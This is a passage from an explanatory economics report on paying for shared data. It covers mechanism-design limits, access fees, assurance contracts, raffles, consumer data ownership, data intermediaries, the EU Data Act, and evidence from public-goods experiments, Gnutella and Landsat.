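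Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that a rule must belong to this family if it always leads to the efficient decision and makes honesty best whatever others do. They also proved that no such rule always collects exactly the cost. Forcing buyers to take part can prevent a deficit but create a surplus instead. Suppose the table costs 14 and each buyer must pay a third of that, 4.67, if the seller produces it. The retailer and the university value it at 9 together, less than their joint share of 9.33, so the seller produces it only because of the bank's report, and the rule charges the bank an extra 0.33. Any general way of returning such surpluses to the buyers would give someone a reason to misreport.

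One way around the theorem is to accept a weaker kind of honesty. The externality rule for data pools, like the mechanism in *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012), leads to the right outcome in a Nash equilibrium, which the parties then have to find. Morgan (2000), in *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries*, describes the laboratory evidence on such rules as mixed, with models of gradual learning predicting behaviour better than equilibrium theory. Reaching Lindahl prices this way may also meet resistance, because people who used to enjoy benefits for free can end up worse off, as Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026) show in *When Do Markets Work?*

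### Why large groups fail to raise the money

Suppose 100 firms could use a dataset that costs $2,000 to produce. Each firm's value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, independently of the others. The total will be close to $5,000, so everyone can be almost certain that the dataset is worth producing. The values reported by any 99 of the firms will nearly always add up to more than $2,000, so no single report is likely to change the decision. Under the VCG rule, nobody then pays anything.

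Firms pay more than the minimum only if a low report might stop the project. The seller could create that risk by requiring reports to total at least $5,000, although the dataset costs only $2,000. The seller would then abandon the project about half the time and collect about $230 on average. According to the revenue formula in Xi and Xie, no truthful and voluntary rule can collect more. A stricter requirement raises more money when the project goes ahead, but stops it more often. To break even on average, the seller would have to abandon this very worthwhile project more than 99.9% of the time.

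Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove the general result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree and people's values are private and independent, the chance that the group goes ahead when doing so is efficient falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that going ahead is efficient.

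The result depends on how the cost changes with the size of the group. Mailath and Postlewaite assume that it grows in proportion to the number of people. The figures below come from applying Xi and Xie's revenue formula, with a normal approximation, to firms like those in the example. They show the highest chance that the dataset is produced under any truthful, voluntary rule that breaks even on average.

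| Firms | Cost of $20 per firm | Fixed cost of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | Not worth producing |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 33% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 80% |

The most that a rule can collect grows with the square root of the number of firms, from $230 with 100 firms to $2,300 with 10,000. Xi and Xie prove that the chance of production falls to zero if the cost grows faster than the square root, while a simple rule brings the chance close to one and still covers the cost if the cost grows sufficiently more slowly. Under this rule, the seller goes ahead unless the total of the firms' reports is unusually far below what was expected. The seller needs to know only the average value in advance.

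For data, the fixed-cost column seems more relevant when more people use an existing type of dataset, since extra copies cost almost nothing. The other column applies when a larger group needs a larger dataset, such as a map that has to cover every member's territory. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, Norman (2002) defends the assumption of growing costs as a way to study projects that need a significant contribution from each person.

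Two other assumptions matter. If every firm were known to value the data at $20 or more, the seller could charge each of them $20. And if firms' values are correlated and the designer of the rule knows exactly how, which is a demanding requirement, the designer can use one firm's report to check another's and achieve all four aims. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) studies a rule designed for uncertainty about people's values and finds that the chance of production again approaches zero as the group grows, even when enough people have high values to make production efficient.

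### What access fees recover

In the cases so far, everyone gets the data once it exists. If the seller can exclude firms that don't pay, a firm that understates how much it values the data risks losing access, even if its understatement doesn't affect whether the data is produced.

Suppose the seller charges each of the 100 firms in the example a flat fee of about $28. About 72 firms pay, and the fees just cover the $2,000 cost on average. A slightly higher fee would allow for years in which fewer firms want the data. The other 28 firms go without data that would have been worth about $380 to them in total, so the net benefit is about $2,620 instead of the $3,000 it would be if every firm had the data. This is still far better than almost never producing the dataset.

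Norman proves that in a large group a fixed fee is almost as good as the best possible voluntary rule, however complicated. Buyers have no reason to lie about how much they value the good, they can choose whether to take part, and their payments cover its cost. The fee falls short only on efficiency, because it excludes people who would benefit from the good but won't pay the fee. Accuracy shaping in a data pool also creates waste through exclusion.

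A single fee may also raise too little to cover the dataset's cost. Here it can raise at most $2,500, from 50 firms that pay $50 each, so the seller can't finance a dataset that costs $3,000, even though it is worth $5,000. Norman shows that as the group grows, the chance that the good is produced approaches one if its cost is below the highest possible fee revenue, and zero if its cost is above it.

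A profit-maximising seller would charge $50 even when the cost is only $2,000. It would earn $500, but the total benefit net of cost would fall to $1,750. In Norman's model, such a seller produces all-or-nothing data in the same cases as a planner who relies on voluntary fees, but charges too much for it. If the seller can also choose the quality, it generally chooses too low a quality.

A seller with few potential customers can also sell before production. Norman describes work by Francesca Cornelli in which a monopolist does better this way, because customers who value the good highly will pay more when their refusal might stop the project. A data vendor could do the same with advance orders from a handful of large firms, but with thousands of customers, one refusal would be less likely to stop the project.

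### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract collects pledges and enforces them only if the total reaches a target. Most crowdfunding sites work this way. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If the project goes ahead only when all ten pledge $80, each person has a reason to pledge if the other nine do, because refusing would stop the project and forfeit their $20 gain.

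However, if two people refuse, no other person's signature makes a difference. Nobody signing is therefore also an equilibrium, so the contract doesn't guarantee efficient provision.

Tabarrok (1998) proposes a solution in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. The entrepreneur promises a bonus to everyone who signed if the project fails. Suppose the bonus is $5. Each person gains $20 by signing if the other nine all sign and $5 if they don't, but gains nothing by refusing in either case. Signing is therefore best whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

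This works because every signature is necessary. If nine signatures at about $89 each were enough, the tenth person could free-ride, and the contract wouldn't determine who that is. The division of the bill is similarly undetermined when several buyers pay one data source. Tabarrok shows that if the data is excludable, so that people who don't sign get no copy, signing is best whatever target the entrepreneur sets.

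The entrepreneur also has to know roughly what the data is worth to people. When values are uncertain, the project can fail and the entrepreneur may have to pay the bonuses, which puts the budget at risk. Tabarrok considers values spread evenly between zero and a maximum, as in the example with 100 firms, and finds that the most profitable contract succeeds about half the time. He says the expected profit, before the cost of the good, grows in proportion to the number of people. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* uses the same formula but finds that profit grows with the square root of that number, which gives about $200 for 100 firms and about $400 for 400. The correction seems right, because it agrees with Xi and Xie's limit, which Tabarrok's figure would exceed once there were enough people. Refund bonuses can stop people from expecting the project to fail, but when thousands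 of people are involved, one person's signature still won't decide whether it succeeds.

Experiments have mostly tested small groups. In the theory in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), the good is always provided as long as the total bonus doesn't exceed the good's net value. Participants in the paper's laboratory experiment responded to the bonuses as predicted, but with systematic deviations.

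*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a larger test with students in groups of ten. Each student had a private value between 20 and 100 for a project that needed 300 in pledges, and the group had two minutes to raise the money. Every project was worth funding. In the bonus campaigns, students whose project failed got their money back plus 20% of the pledges that qualified.

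| Bonus | Successful campaigns | Average shortfall when campaigns failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| On all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| On pledges in the first minute only | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant, but paying bonuses only for early pledges cost less. In failed campaigns, about 22% of students pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with about 8% when there was one. Bonuses therefore reduced free-riding, but a third of worthwhile projects still failed under the more successful scheme. Students often waited until the last few seconds to see what others would do.

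Bonuses may help when a buyer needs data from several sellers, such as patient records from hospitals in every region, and each seller is tempted to hold out for a higher price. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which owners of separate assets received a bonus if they agreed to sell but too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher than without the bonus, and groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

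A bonus may also reassure buyers who can't inspect data before paying. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), Cason and colleagues argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses, because they are less likely to have to pay them.

### Raffles with a fixed prize

Charities often sell raffle tickets and keep what is left after paying for the prize. Morgan shows that a raffle raises more money for a shared good than asking for donations, even if the buyers care only about their own expected gain.

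Take again the two buyers who each lose 8/(1 + e) when e units of effort go into the data, and who voluntarily pay for 1.83 units instead of the optimal 3. Now suppose they buy tickets for a prize of R, and whatever the tickets raise beyond R pays for effort. If both buy the same number, one more dollar of tickets raises a buyer's expected winnings by R/(2(R + e)), so each keeps buying until

8/(1 + e)² + R/(2(R + e)) = 1.

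| Prize | Effort | Each buyer's spending on tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 51.47 |

A ticket improves the data for the other buyer but lowers the other buyer's chance of winning. This harm partly offsets the benefit, which buyers ignore when they contribute voluntarily. Effort gets closer to 3 as the prize grows, but never reaches it.

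A raffle can raise more for the good than donations only if the prize is fixed in advance. In a "50-50" raffle, the winner gets half the takings, so each extra ticket enlarges the prize but lowers the other players' chances of winning it. Morgan proves that these two effects exactly offset each other, so the raffle raises no more than donations would.

A fixed-prize raffle is voluntary, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's values. The organiser can't lose money if it refunds tickets when sales don't cover the prize. The raffle is not fully efficient, and it comes close to the optimum only if buyers accept large gambles. With a prize of 100, each of the two firms stakes about 51 on an even chance of winning, to reduce a loss of less than 3. Morgan assumes that people don't mind risk, which is hard to believe of firms.

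Duffy and Matros (2021) report in *All-pay auctions versus lotteries as provisional fixed-prize fundraising mechanisms* that fixed-prize schemes have generally raised more than voluntary contributions in experiments. But in one door-to-door campaign, a lottery with a $1,000 prize raised only $688. In a field test with 300 participants per scheme, simple donations raised more than a lottery for a games console, possibly because the prize weakened people's wish to give.

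In their own laboratory experiment, Duffy and Matros refunded contributions if the total didn't cover the prize. They compared lotteries with auctions in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins, using groups of two or ten. People mostly contributed more than the theory predicted, and the two schemes funded similar amounts of the shared good. The Rotary Club of Pawtucket, Rhode Island, used a similar refund rule in a 2011 raffle. It offered 300 tickets at $100 each for a $10,000 prize and promised refunds if it sold fewer than 150. It sold 276, which left $17,600 after the prize but before the cost of a lunch for ticket holders.

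### Paying through taxes

With tax funding, participation is no longer voluntary. If a government charges each of the 100 firms $20 and gives all of them the dataset, the total benefit net of cost is the full $3,000, about $380 more than with the access fee. But about 20 firms pay more than the data is worth to them.

The government could hold a vote to find out whether the dataset is worth producing. About 80 of the 100 firms would support the $20 tax, so the vote would lead to the right decision. Norman notes that simple voting schemes with equal cost shares do better in large groups than the best voluntary rule, because raising the money is no longer a problem.

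However, the result of a majority vote doesn't depend on how much each voter stands to gain or lose. If the bank, the retailer and the university split the cost of 13 equally, each pays 4.33. The bank and the retailer outvote the university, which loses 1.33. But if the table were worth only 3 to the retailer, the bank would lose the vote two to one, and the government would reject a table that costs 13 and is worth 15 in total.

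## Would giving people ownership of their data help?

The payment rules discussed so far determine who pays for data, but not who may sell it. Cars, phones and hospitals generate data about the people who use them, and in the United States the firm that collects this data usually controls it. Jones and Tonetti argue that people should own the data about them, because firms have a reason to keep it from others that people mostly don't share.

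### What data adds to production

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each unit that people consume generates one unit of data, as each mile in a self-driving car does. A firm's output is

output = workers × data^η,

where η measures how much data matters and is 0.06 in the main example. Doubling the number of workers doubles output, and doubling the data as well adds another 4%. Output therefore grows more than in proportion to the inputs, which economists call increasing returns. As with Romer's disk-drive design, a firm can train its driving software once and use it in every car.

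Sharing strengthens this effect. All firms can use the same bundle of other firms' data at once, so the data available to each grows with the number of firms. In the main example, doubling the population raises consumption per person by about 32% if firms share data and by 26% if they don't. The 26% comes from the wider variety of products in a larger economy.

### Why firms hoard data and consumers sell it

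A firm that sells its data earns money but also helps competitors replace it. In the example, the yearly chance that a newcomer takes over a firm's product is 0.2 times the square of the share of data it sells. A firm that sold everything would last five years on average. Firms sell only 13% of their data, which keeps the risk at about 0.3% a year.

Shareholders lose everything when a newcomer takes over, but society doesn't, because the product stays on the market under a new owner. Firms therefore hoard data to avoid a loss that falls mostly on their shareholders. They also use all the data on their own customers, because they ignore the harm to privacy.

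Tonetti points out that car buyers care about price and quality, not about which company survives. If they owned their driving data, they could sell it to both Tesla and its competitors. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that Tesla would then charge more for its cars, but say the income from data could offset this.

The model's results for the four arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Share of data the firm itself uses | Share other firms use | Consumption per person | Welfare |
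|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 56% | 56% | 45.3 | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 44.7 | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 40.7 | 0.925 |
| Law bans data sales | 100% | 0% | 22.4 | 0.396 |

A welfare figure of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be at the optimum if they consumed 7.5% less. Consumers sell slightly too little data because firms' market power keeps its price at three quarters of its value to society. A ban on sales protects privacy, but Tonetti told the American Economic Association that it does so "in a really costly way".

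### How much do the figures depend on the assumptions?

Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for the US economy. They set η to 0.06 because they guess that data accounts for no more than about 5% of GDP. They also assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad for that person as losing 10% of their consumption.

Consumer ownership keeps its advantage over firm ownership even when these numbers change a lot. When Jones and Tonetti varied the cost of privacy and the risk of replacement, welfare was on average 5.5% higher with consumer ownership. Firm ownership produced higher welfare only when firms faced little risk of replacement and people cared a great deal about privacy, and the difference was at most 0.2%. With η at 0.12, the largest difference in favor of firm ownership was 0.7%.

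The large loss predicted from a ban is less convincing. The example has about 100,000 products, and data about each one is equally useful to the makers of all the others. At the optimum, each firm has over 50,000 times as much data relative to its output as it would under a ban. If only 100 firms could learn from one another, the same formula implies that the missing data would cut consumption by about 23% rather than half. Jones and Tonetti say the model may suit a single industry better, such as radiology or self-driving cars, but no such industry has 100,000 products. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's objection that one firm's data may be of little use to another matters most for this estimate.

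The case for consumer ownership also requires that people can't promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, Tesla might offer its customers a discount for exclusive access, and the data would be as restricted as before. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming either that such promises aren't credible or that the law forbids exclusive contracts.

### Why competing buyers may not pay more

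Owning data doesn't guarantee a good price for it. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* studies intermediaries that buy data from a consumer and sell it to a firm. Suppose a location history is worth 100 to an advertiser, and the advertiser's use of it harms the consumer by 20. If the consumer could sell it only once, two intermediaries would bid the price up to 100, leaving the consumer with a net gain of 80.

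But data is non-rivalrous, so the consumer can sell it to both intermediaries. Suppose intermediary 1 offers 20, just enough to cover the harm. If intermediary 2 offers 30, the consumer accepts both offers and collects 50. The two intermediaries now have the same data to sell, so they undercut each other until its price is zero, and intermediary 2 loses the 30 it paid. Intermediary 2 can foresee this, so it makes no offer. Intermediary 1 buys the data for 20, sells it for 100 and keeps 80, as a monopolist would.

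Competition does help when consumers benefit from the use of their data. If the advertiser's use were worth 20 to the consumer, a monopolist intermediary could charge 20 to pass on the data. A competitor could undercut this fee, because a consumer who has to pay will deal only with the cheapest intermediary. Competition can therefore eliminate the fees consumers pay without raising the payments they receive.

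Dividing different kinds of data among intermediaries can also help. In one of Ichihashi's examples, a consumer loses $20 if a firm gets both their location and their financial data, but nothing if it gets only one. A single intermediary that collects both pays $20, which only covers the consumer's loss. If two intermediaries collect one kind each, both pay $20, because the consumer could avoid the whole loss by refusing either one. The consumer then receives $40 and loses $20, for a net gain of $20.

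In the location example, the advertiser gets the data whatever the consumer is paid, so the low payment is unfair to the consumer but not wasteful. Consumers do better in Jones and Tonetti's model because it assumes that the threat of new competitors keeps intermediaries' profits at zero. In Ichihashi's model, new competitors pose no such threat, because a newcomer that bought the same data would drive the data's price to zero.

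The result is weaker if consumers want only one of the services that intermediaries offer in return for data, or if intermediaries can still earn money from data that others have. It disappears if an intermediary can pay on condition that the consumer sells to nobody else. The payment then rises to 100, as it would for a rivalrous good. But the intermediary would have to track its customers' dealings with competitors, which is difficult if people can use several identities.

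### When a platform decides what merchants learn

Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024), in *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, find that trade can be inefficient even if no buyer of data has market power. In their model, the platform takes the price of data as given and earns no profit. One person's data also reveals nothing about anyone else, unlike in the models of correlated personal data. The inefficiency arises because merchants reach consumers through the platform, which decides how much merchants learn about those consumers.

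Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and 100 casual buyers value it at 1 while 200 keen buyers value it at 2. Buyers who sell their data to the platform reveal how much they value the product and gain access to the merchant, but they give up some outside benefit, such as privacy or the chance to shop elsewhere.

If the merchant knew each buyer's value, it would charge that value and leave buyers with no gain. A platform that wants to help consumers can prevent this by grouping equal numbers of casual and keen buyers together and not telling the merchant who is who. The merchant then earns as much by charging everyone 1 as by charging 2 and selling to half of them, and the model assumes it charges 1. Each keen buyer gains 1. The casual buyers gain nothing from the purchase, although the low price depends on their being in the group.

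Suppose the platform values each unit of consumers' gain at 0.5. It will then pay at most 0.5 for a casual buyer's data. Whether people sell too little or too much depends on the outside benefit:

- **Too little:** If the outside benefit is 0.6, casual buyers refuse to sell. The merchant would charge the remaining keen buyers 2, so they don't sell either. Each pair of buyers would have created a gain of 1 for the keen buyer and 0.5 for the platform, while giving up only 1.2. With 100 pairs, the total loss is 30.
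- **Too much:** If the outside benefit is 0.2, all the casual buyers sell, and so do all 200 keen buyers. The low-price group has room for only 100 keen buyers, so each has an even chance of gaining 1. The other 100 create no extra gain by selling, but give up 20 in total.

These totals leave out the merchant's profit, though Galperti and colleagues say that including it doesn't change their main results.

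The inefficiency disappears if the platform gives more weight to the merchant's profit than to consumers' welfare. The platform then tells the merchant how much each consumer values the product, so no consumer's gain depends on who else is in a group. Consumers gain nothing from their purchases, but competition for their data passes the platform's gain on to them through the price they are paid for it.

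### Data unions, taxes and prices that depend on use

Galperti and colleagues propose three remedies, including a data union that collects its members' data, decides what to sell and shares out the proceeds. When the outside benefit is 0.6, the union sells the data of 100 casual and 100 keen buyers to the platform for 50. The casual buyers need 60 to compensate them for what they give up, so the keen buyers contribute the other 10 and are still 30 better off as a group. When the outside benefit is 0.2, the union avoids the waste by selling only half of the keen buyers' data.

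Members can leave the union but can't veto a sale, so who benefits depends on who runs it. If the union served the platform instead of its members, the same people's data would be sold, but the platform would keep the whole gain. A union could also solve the problem in Ichihashi's model by bargaining for everyone and refusing to sell the same data twice. *Antitrust Regulation and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* likewise favours a union that coordinates users, arguing that data markets and privacy protections can't fully solve the problem.

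Another remedy is a tax on data sales that varies with the type of data. With an outside benefit of 0.6, the government would pay 0.1 to each casual buyer who sells data and charge 0.4 to each keen buyer who does. It would have 30 left over to return to consumers. But to set these rates, it would need to know how much each type of buyer gains and gives up.

The third remedy lets the price of data depend on its use, much as Lindahl prices depend on each user's benefit. Casual buyers receive 0.9 for joining the low-price group, and keen buyers pay 0.4 to join it. The platform pays the difference of 0.5, which is what each pair is worth to it. This remedy requires a separate price for every use and some way to ensure that the platform uses the data only as agreed. European privacy law already requires firms to specify their purpose when they collect personal data, but not to price each purpose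 separately.

### Why the models disagree

The models assume different uses of data. Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave out price discrimination, so in their model data's only effects are to improve products and reduce privacy. Galperti and colleagues study a merchant that wants to use data to charge people more. The case for consumer ownership therefore seems stronger for medical scans and driving records than for shopping histories. Another consideration, raised by Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) in *Privacy for Sale*, is whether the customers who most want a product are also those who most dislike further use of their data.

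Exclusive contracts also bring back hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's model, but get the consumer the full value of the data in Ichihashi's. Ichihashi's model has only one final user, so an exclusive contract with an intermediary excludes nobody. In a market with more users, an exclusive intermediary that made no products of its own would have little reason to hoard data. But it might still charge a price that excluded some users, like the seller who charged 6 for the purchase records and lost the university as a buyer.

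Without exclusivity, there is less reason to spend money on better data, as with the one-off sales in Liu and colleagues' model. This problem doesn't arise in Jones and Tonetti's model because data there is a free by-product of consumption.

*Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data (2026)*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, argues for a well-designed market that pays users for their data. It rejects unrestricted access by platforms and rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Ichihashi's result suggests that allowing this trade may not be enough to get users a good price.

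### Forcing firms to share

A government could require firms to share data without changing who owns it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making firms share 56% of their data would bring sharing to the optimal level without changing how much they collect per sale. But some firms pay to create data, as Waymo did when it built artificial towns to test its cars. In their lecture slides, Jones and Tonetti list a weaker incentive to collect data among the costs of forced sharing.

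Suppose a tractor maker can install sensors for 40. The data is worth 60 to the maker if it keeps the data to itself, but only 30 if independent repair shops have it too. Sharing is worth 50 to the repair shops and farmers. Once the sensors are in place, sharing raises the total value from 60 to 80. But if the maker expects to have to share, it would spend 40 to gain 30, so it leaves the sensors out of its next model. Society then loses the net gain of 20 it would have had even without sharing.

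The maker would install the sensors if the repair shops paid it at least 10 for the data. Farmers might also pay more for a tractor whose data they could share. Forced sharing therefore does the most harm when the firm can't charge for access and the data is expensive to collect. Fang and Kim found that strong access rules for platform data pose the same danger.

### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act requires firms to share data when a user asks. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, people and businesses that use connected products can access the data they help generate and pass it on. DIHK's *Data Act*, a guide from the German chambers of commerce, lists home appliances, wearables, vehicles and farm machinery among the products covered. For example, a farmer can have a tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop while the manufacturer keeps its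 own copy.

Most of the EU Data Act's rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Clifford Chance's *EU Data Act* (2025) explains that products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also meet design requirements meant to give users direct access to their data. The Act also restricts unfair contract terms and gives public bodies access to business data in some cases.

Several safeguards protect firms that hold data. A firm can refuse a request that would reveal trade secrets, but only if serious economic damage is highly likely despite protective measures. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating data* (2026) notes that the firm needs objective evidence in each case and can't refuse access to whole categories of data. Pekin & Pekin's *EU Data Act and Potential Implications Beyond the EU* explains that most products made by small and very small companies are exempt from the sharing rules.

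Article 9 of the Act lets a firm charge other businesses reasonable compensation for data, but users get it free. This compensation resembles the payment that gives the manufacturer a reason to keep the sensors in the tractor. Articles 4 and 6 forbid recipients from using the data to develop a competing connected product. That reduces a manufacturer's fear of being replaced, but it also rules out much of what Jones and Tonetti hope for, such as one carmaker improving its cars with another's data. The Act is more likely to help repair shops and other related services.

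Early evidence suggests that few people have used their new rights. *Connected Products & the EU Data Act* (Wiesemann, 2026) describes requests for access as "still limited". In a survey it presents, 74% of participants reported no user requests for the information that firms must provide before a sale. Only 20% had finished identifying and classifying their data, and 29% had not started. Wiesemann works for the appliance maker BSH, which has to comply with the Act, so this is a manufacturer's view.

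Low demand might mean that one household's appliance data is worth little to anyone else, which would fit the objection that Jones and Tonetti overrate shared data. But people may also not know their rights or find the process too much trouble. The design requirements should make access easier, but they took effect only in September 2026 and don't cover older products.

Firms have also faced legal uncertainty and little pressure from regulators. When the law took effect, heise online's *Data Act* reported that experts were unsure whether it covered data collected earlier. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026), there were no reports of major enforcement actions by June 2026, and EU countries were still setting up their enforcement systems. The low number of requests is therefore weak evidence of how much sharing the Act could eventually produce, and it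 doesn't show whether manufacturers now collect less data.

Some large technology companies opposed the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes that would strengthen trade secret protection, as Nemko's *EU Data Act Regulation* describes. Stronger protection would give firms more reason to collect data, but also more grounds for refusing to share it.

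## How much free-riding and waste is seen in practice?

The EU Data Act is new, but researchers have tested some of the other predictions for decades. They have good evidence on how much people contribute to a shared good and how many users a price excludes. They have less evidence on markets with several buyers and sellers, such as the market for AI training data.

### Public-goods games in the laboratory

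In a public-goods game, each player receives money and decides how much to put into a project that benefits the whole group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran such a game with 112 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the student who contributed it. Each student would end the round with 20 tokens if all four kept everything, and with 32 if all four contributed everything.

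A selfish player in this game contributes nothing, because even the first token isn't worth giving. Free-riding is less extreme in most models of data. In the earlier example with two buyers, a buyer who can't rely on the other still pays for 1.83 units of effort.

In 12 earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, players contributed about 40–60% of their money in the first rounds. But in the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the others gave very little.

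Fehr and Gächter's students played ten rounds of this kind and ten in which they could see what each group member had contributed and pay to punish one another. Each punishment point reduced the target's income for that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round and were very unlikely to meet the same people again. Punishing costs money and brings no material benefit, so selfish players would never do it and the option should make no difference.

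In fact it made a large difference, as these average contributions out of 20 tokens show:

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Every token contributed creates the same gain, so the contribution figures also show how much of the possible gain was wasted. Without punishment, students in changing groups achieved less than 10% of the possible gain in the last round. Students in fixed groups with punishment achieved 91%, before subtracting the cost of punishment.

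That cost can be high when the threat of punishment doesn't deter free-riding and members have to carry it out. Suppose three members contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If each of the three then spends 2 tokens to assign two punishment points, the free-rider loses 60% of its income and keeps 17.6 tokens, less than the 32 it would have had if it had contributed. But the group now has 83.6 tokens in total instead of 116, hardly more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed.

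The threat of punishment seemed to work. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, whether the half with punishment came first or second. In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of their income for the round.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to data. The students could see exactly what each person had contributed, whereas the server in federated learning receives only changes to a model. The stakes were also low, since the students earned an average of $34 for about two hours. A student may pay 2 tokens out of annoyance to punish someone, but a manager would have to justify the expense to an employer.

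### Why people give more than they have to

Fehr and Gächter explain the results by differences between players. Some are selfish, but others are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do the same. Many people also dislike being exploited. When they can't punish a free-rider, their only way to respond is to stop contributing too.

Contributions can decline even without any completely selfish players. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation: many people want to contribute, but a little less than others do. Suppose everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. An average contribution of 10 tokens then falls to 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth. This is close to what the students in changing groups gave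 at the end, though the 80% is only an illustration.

This suggests that generous contributions in a data pool's first year are weak evidence that the pool will last. A pool might keep its conditional cooperators longer by showing members what others contribute, but only if those contributions are worth matching.

### Sharing files on Gnutella

Gnutella was a network for sharing files, mainly music, without a central server. Users searched one another's computers and copied what they found. Nobody checked who contributed, and users who offered no files could download as much as anyone else.

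For *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) recorded messages on the Gnutella network for 24 hours in August 2000. They counted 33,335 computers and about 3.1 million shared files. About 66% of the computers shared no files. The top 1% shared 37% of the files, and the top 20% shared 98%.

Many of the shared files were also of little use to others. Adar and Huberman looked separately at 11,585 computers that shared files and found that 63% of them never answered a search, while the top 1% provided 47% of the answers. The number of files on a computer had almost no relation to the number of searches it answered, and the one that answered the most shared only 695 files.

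Adar and Huberman recall that older computer bulletin boards required users to upload files before they could download any, and that users complied by uploading their own bad artwork or randomly generated text. Data pools that reward members by the number of records they bring could have the same problem. A hospital that has to bring 500 records to get the full model might bring the 500 that are easiest to collect.

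Adar and Huberman couldn't tell how much each Gnutella user downloaded, because searches on the network were anonymous. Some of the computers that offered no files may not have downloaded any either, in which case their owners were not free-riding. The study also looks only at the sharing of finished files, most of which the users had not made, so it doesn't show whether free copying led musicians to record less.

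A high share of free-riders also does not mean that much is wasted. One computer can supply a song to everyone if its connection can handle the demand. In the earlier example with two buyers, the waste was the same whether they split the bill or one of them paid it all. The concentration of sharing on Gnutella resembles what Karimireddy and colleagues predict, which is that only the member with the lowest cost collects data. In their model, waste depends on how much data the pool ends up with, regardless of who provides it.

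Adar and Huberman expected waste on Gnutella because a connection, unlike a file, is rivalrous. If a few computers handle most downloads, their connections fill up and other users have to wait. They warned that the network might collapse.

Gnutella had not done so five years later, when about two million people were using it at any one time. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, found that only 15% of the computers they contacted offered no files. They cite an earlier estimate of 25% for 2002 and suggest that faster connections and encouragement from software makers explain the decline. But Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, concluded that the network's performance was getting worse.

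The 15% figure is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues could contact only 18.5% of the 2.2 million computers they found. Most of the others were behind firewalls or had left the network. The true share of free-riders could be anywhere from about 3%, if all the unreachable computers offered files, to about 84%, if none did. Zhao and colleagues also cite a share of 68% for eDonkey, a similar network. Free-riding was common on these networks, but these studies don't establish whether it became more or less common.

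### What happened when Landsat images became free

The clearest evidence that prices keep users away from existing data comes from Landsat, a series of US government satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the archive, charged for the images until 2008, when it made them free.

According to USGS (2023), the archive delivered 25,000 scenes in fiscal year 2001, the most in any year before the change. In fiscal year 2009, users downloaded more than a million. Another USGS account gives daily figures of 53 scenes with a charge and 5,775 without one. Use rose by a factor of 40 to 110, depending on the measure.

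Other things changed besides the price. The agency built tools to deliver and process images in bulk, and computers became more powerful. Some of the extra downloads probably had little value, because people take more of something when it is free. But a count of scenes may miss part of the benefit. Some research needs every image of an area over several decades, and few scientists could afford that when they had to pay for each one. These images are complements in the sense used earlier, and the charges on each one add up.

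Taxpayers funded the satellites both before and after the data became free, so free access put little of the production money at risk. According to Geospatial World, sales brought in only $4.5–5 million a year at their peak. Most of this was public money, since the buyers were federal agencies, their contractors and universities with government funding. Each sale also had administrative costs. The charge therefore mostly moved money between public budgets, and it kept users out.

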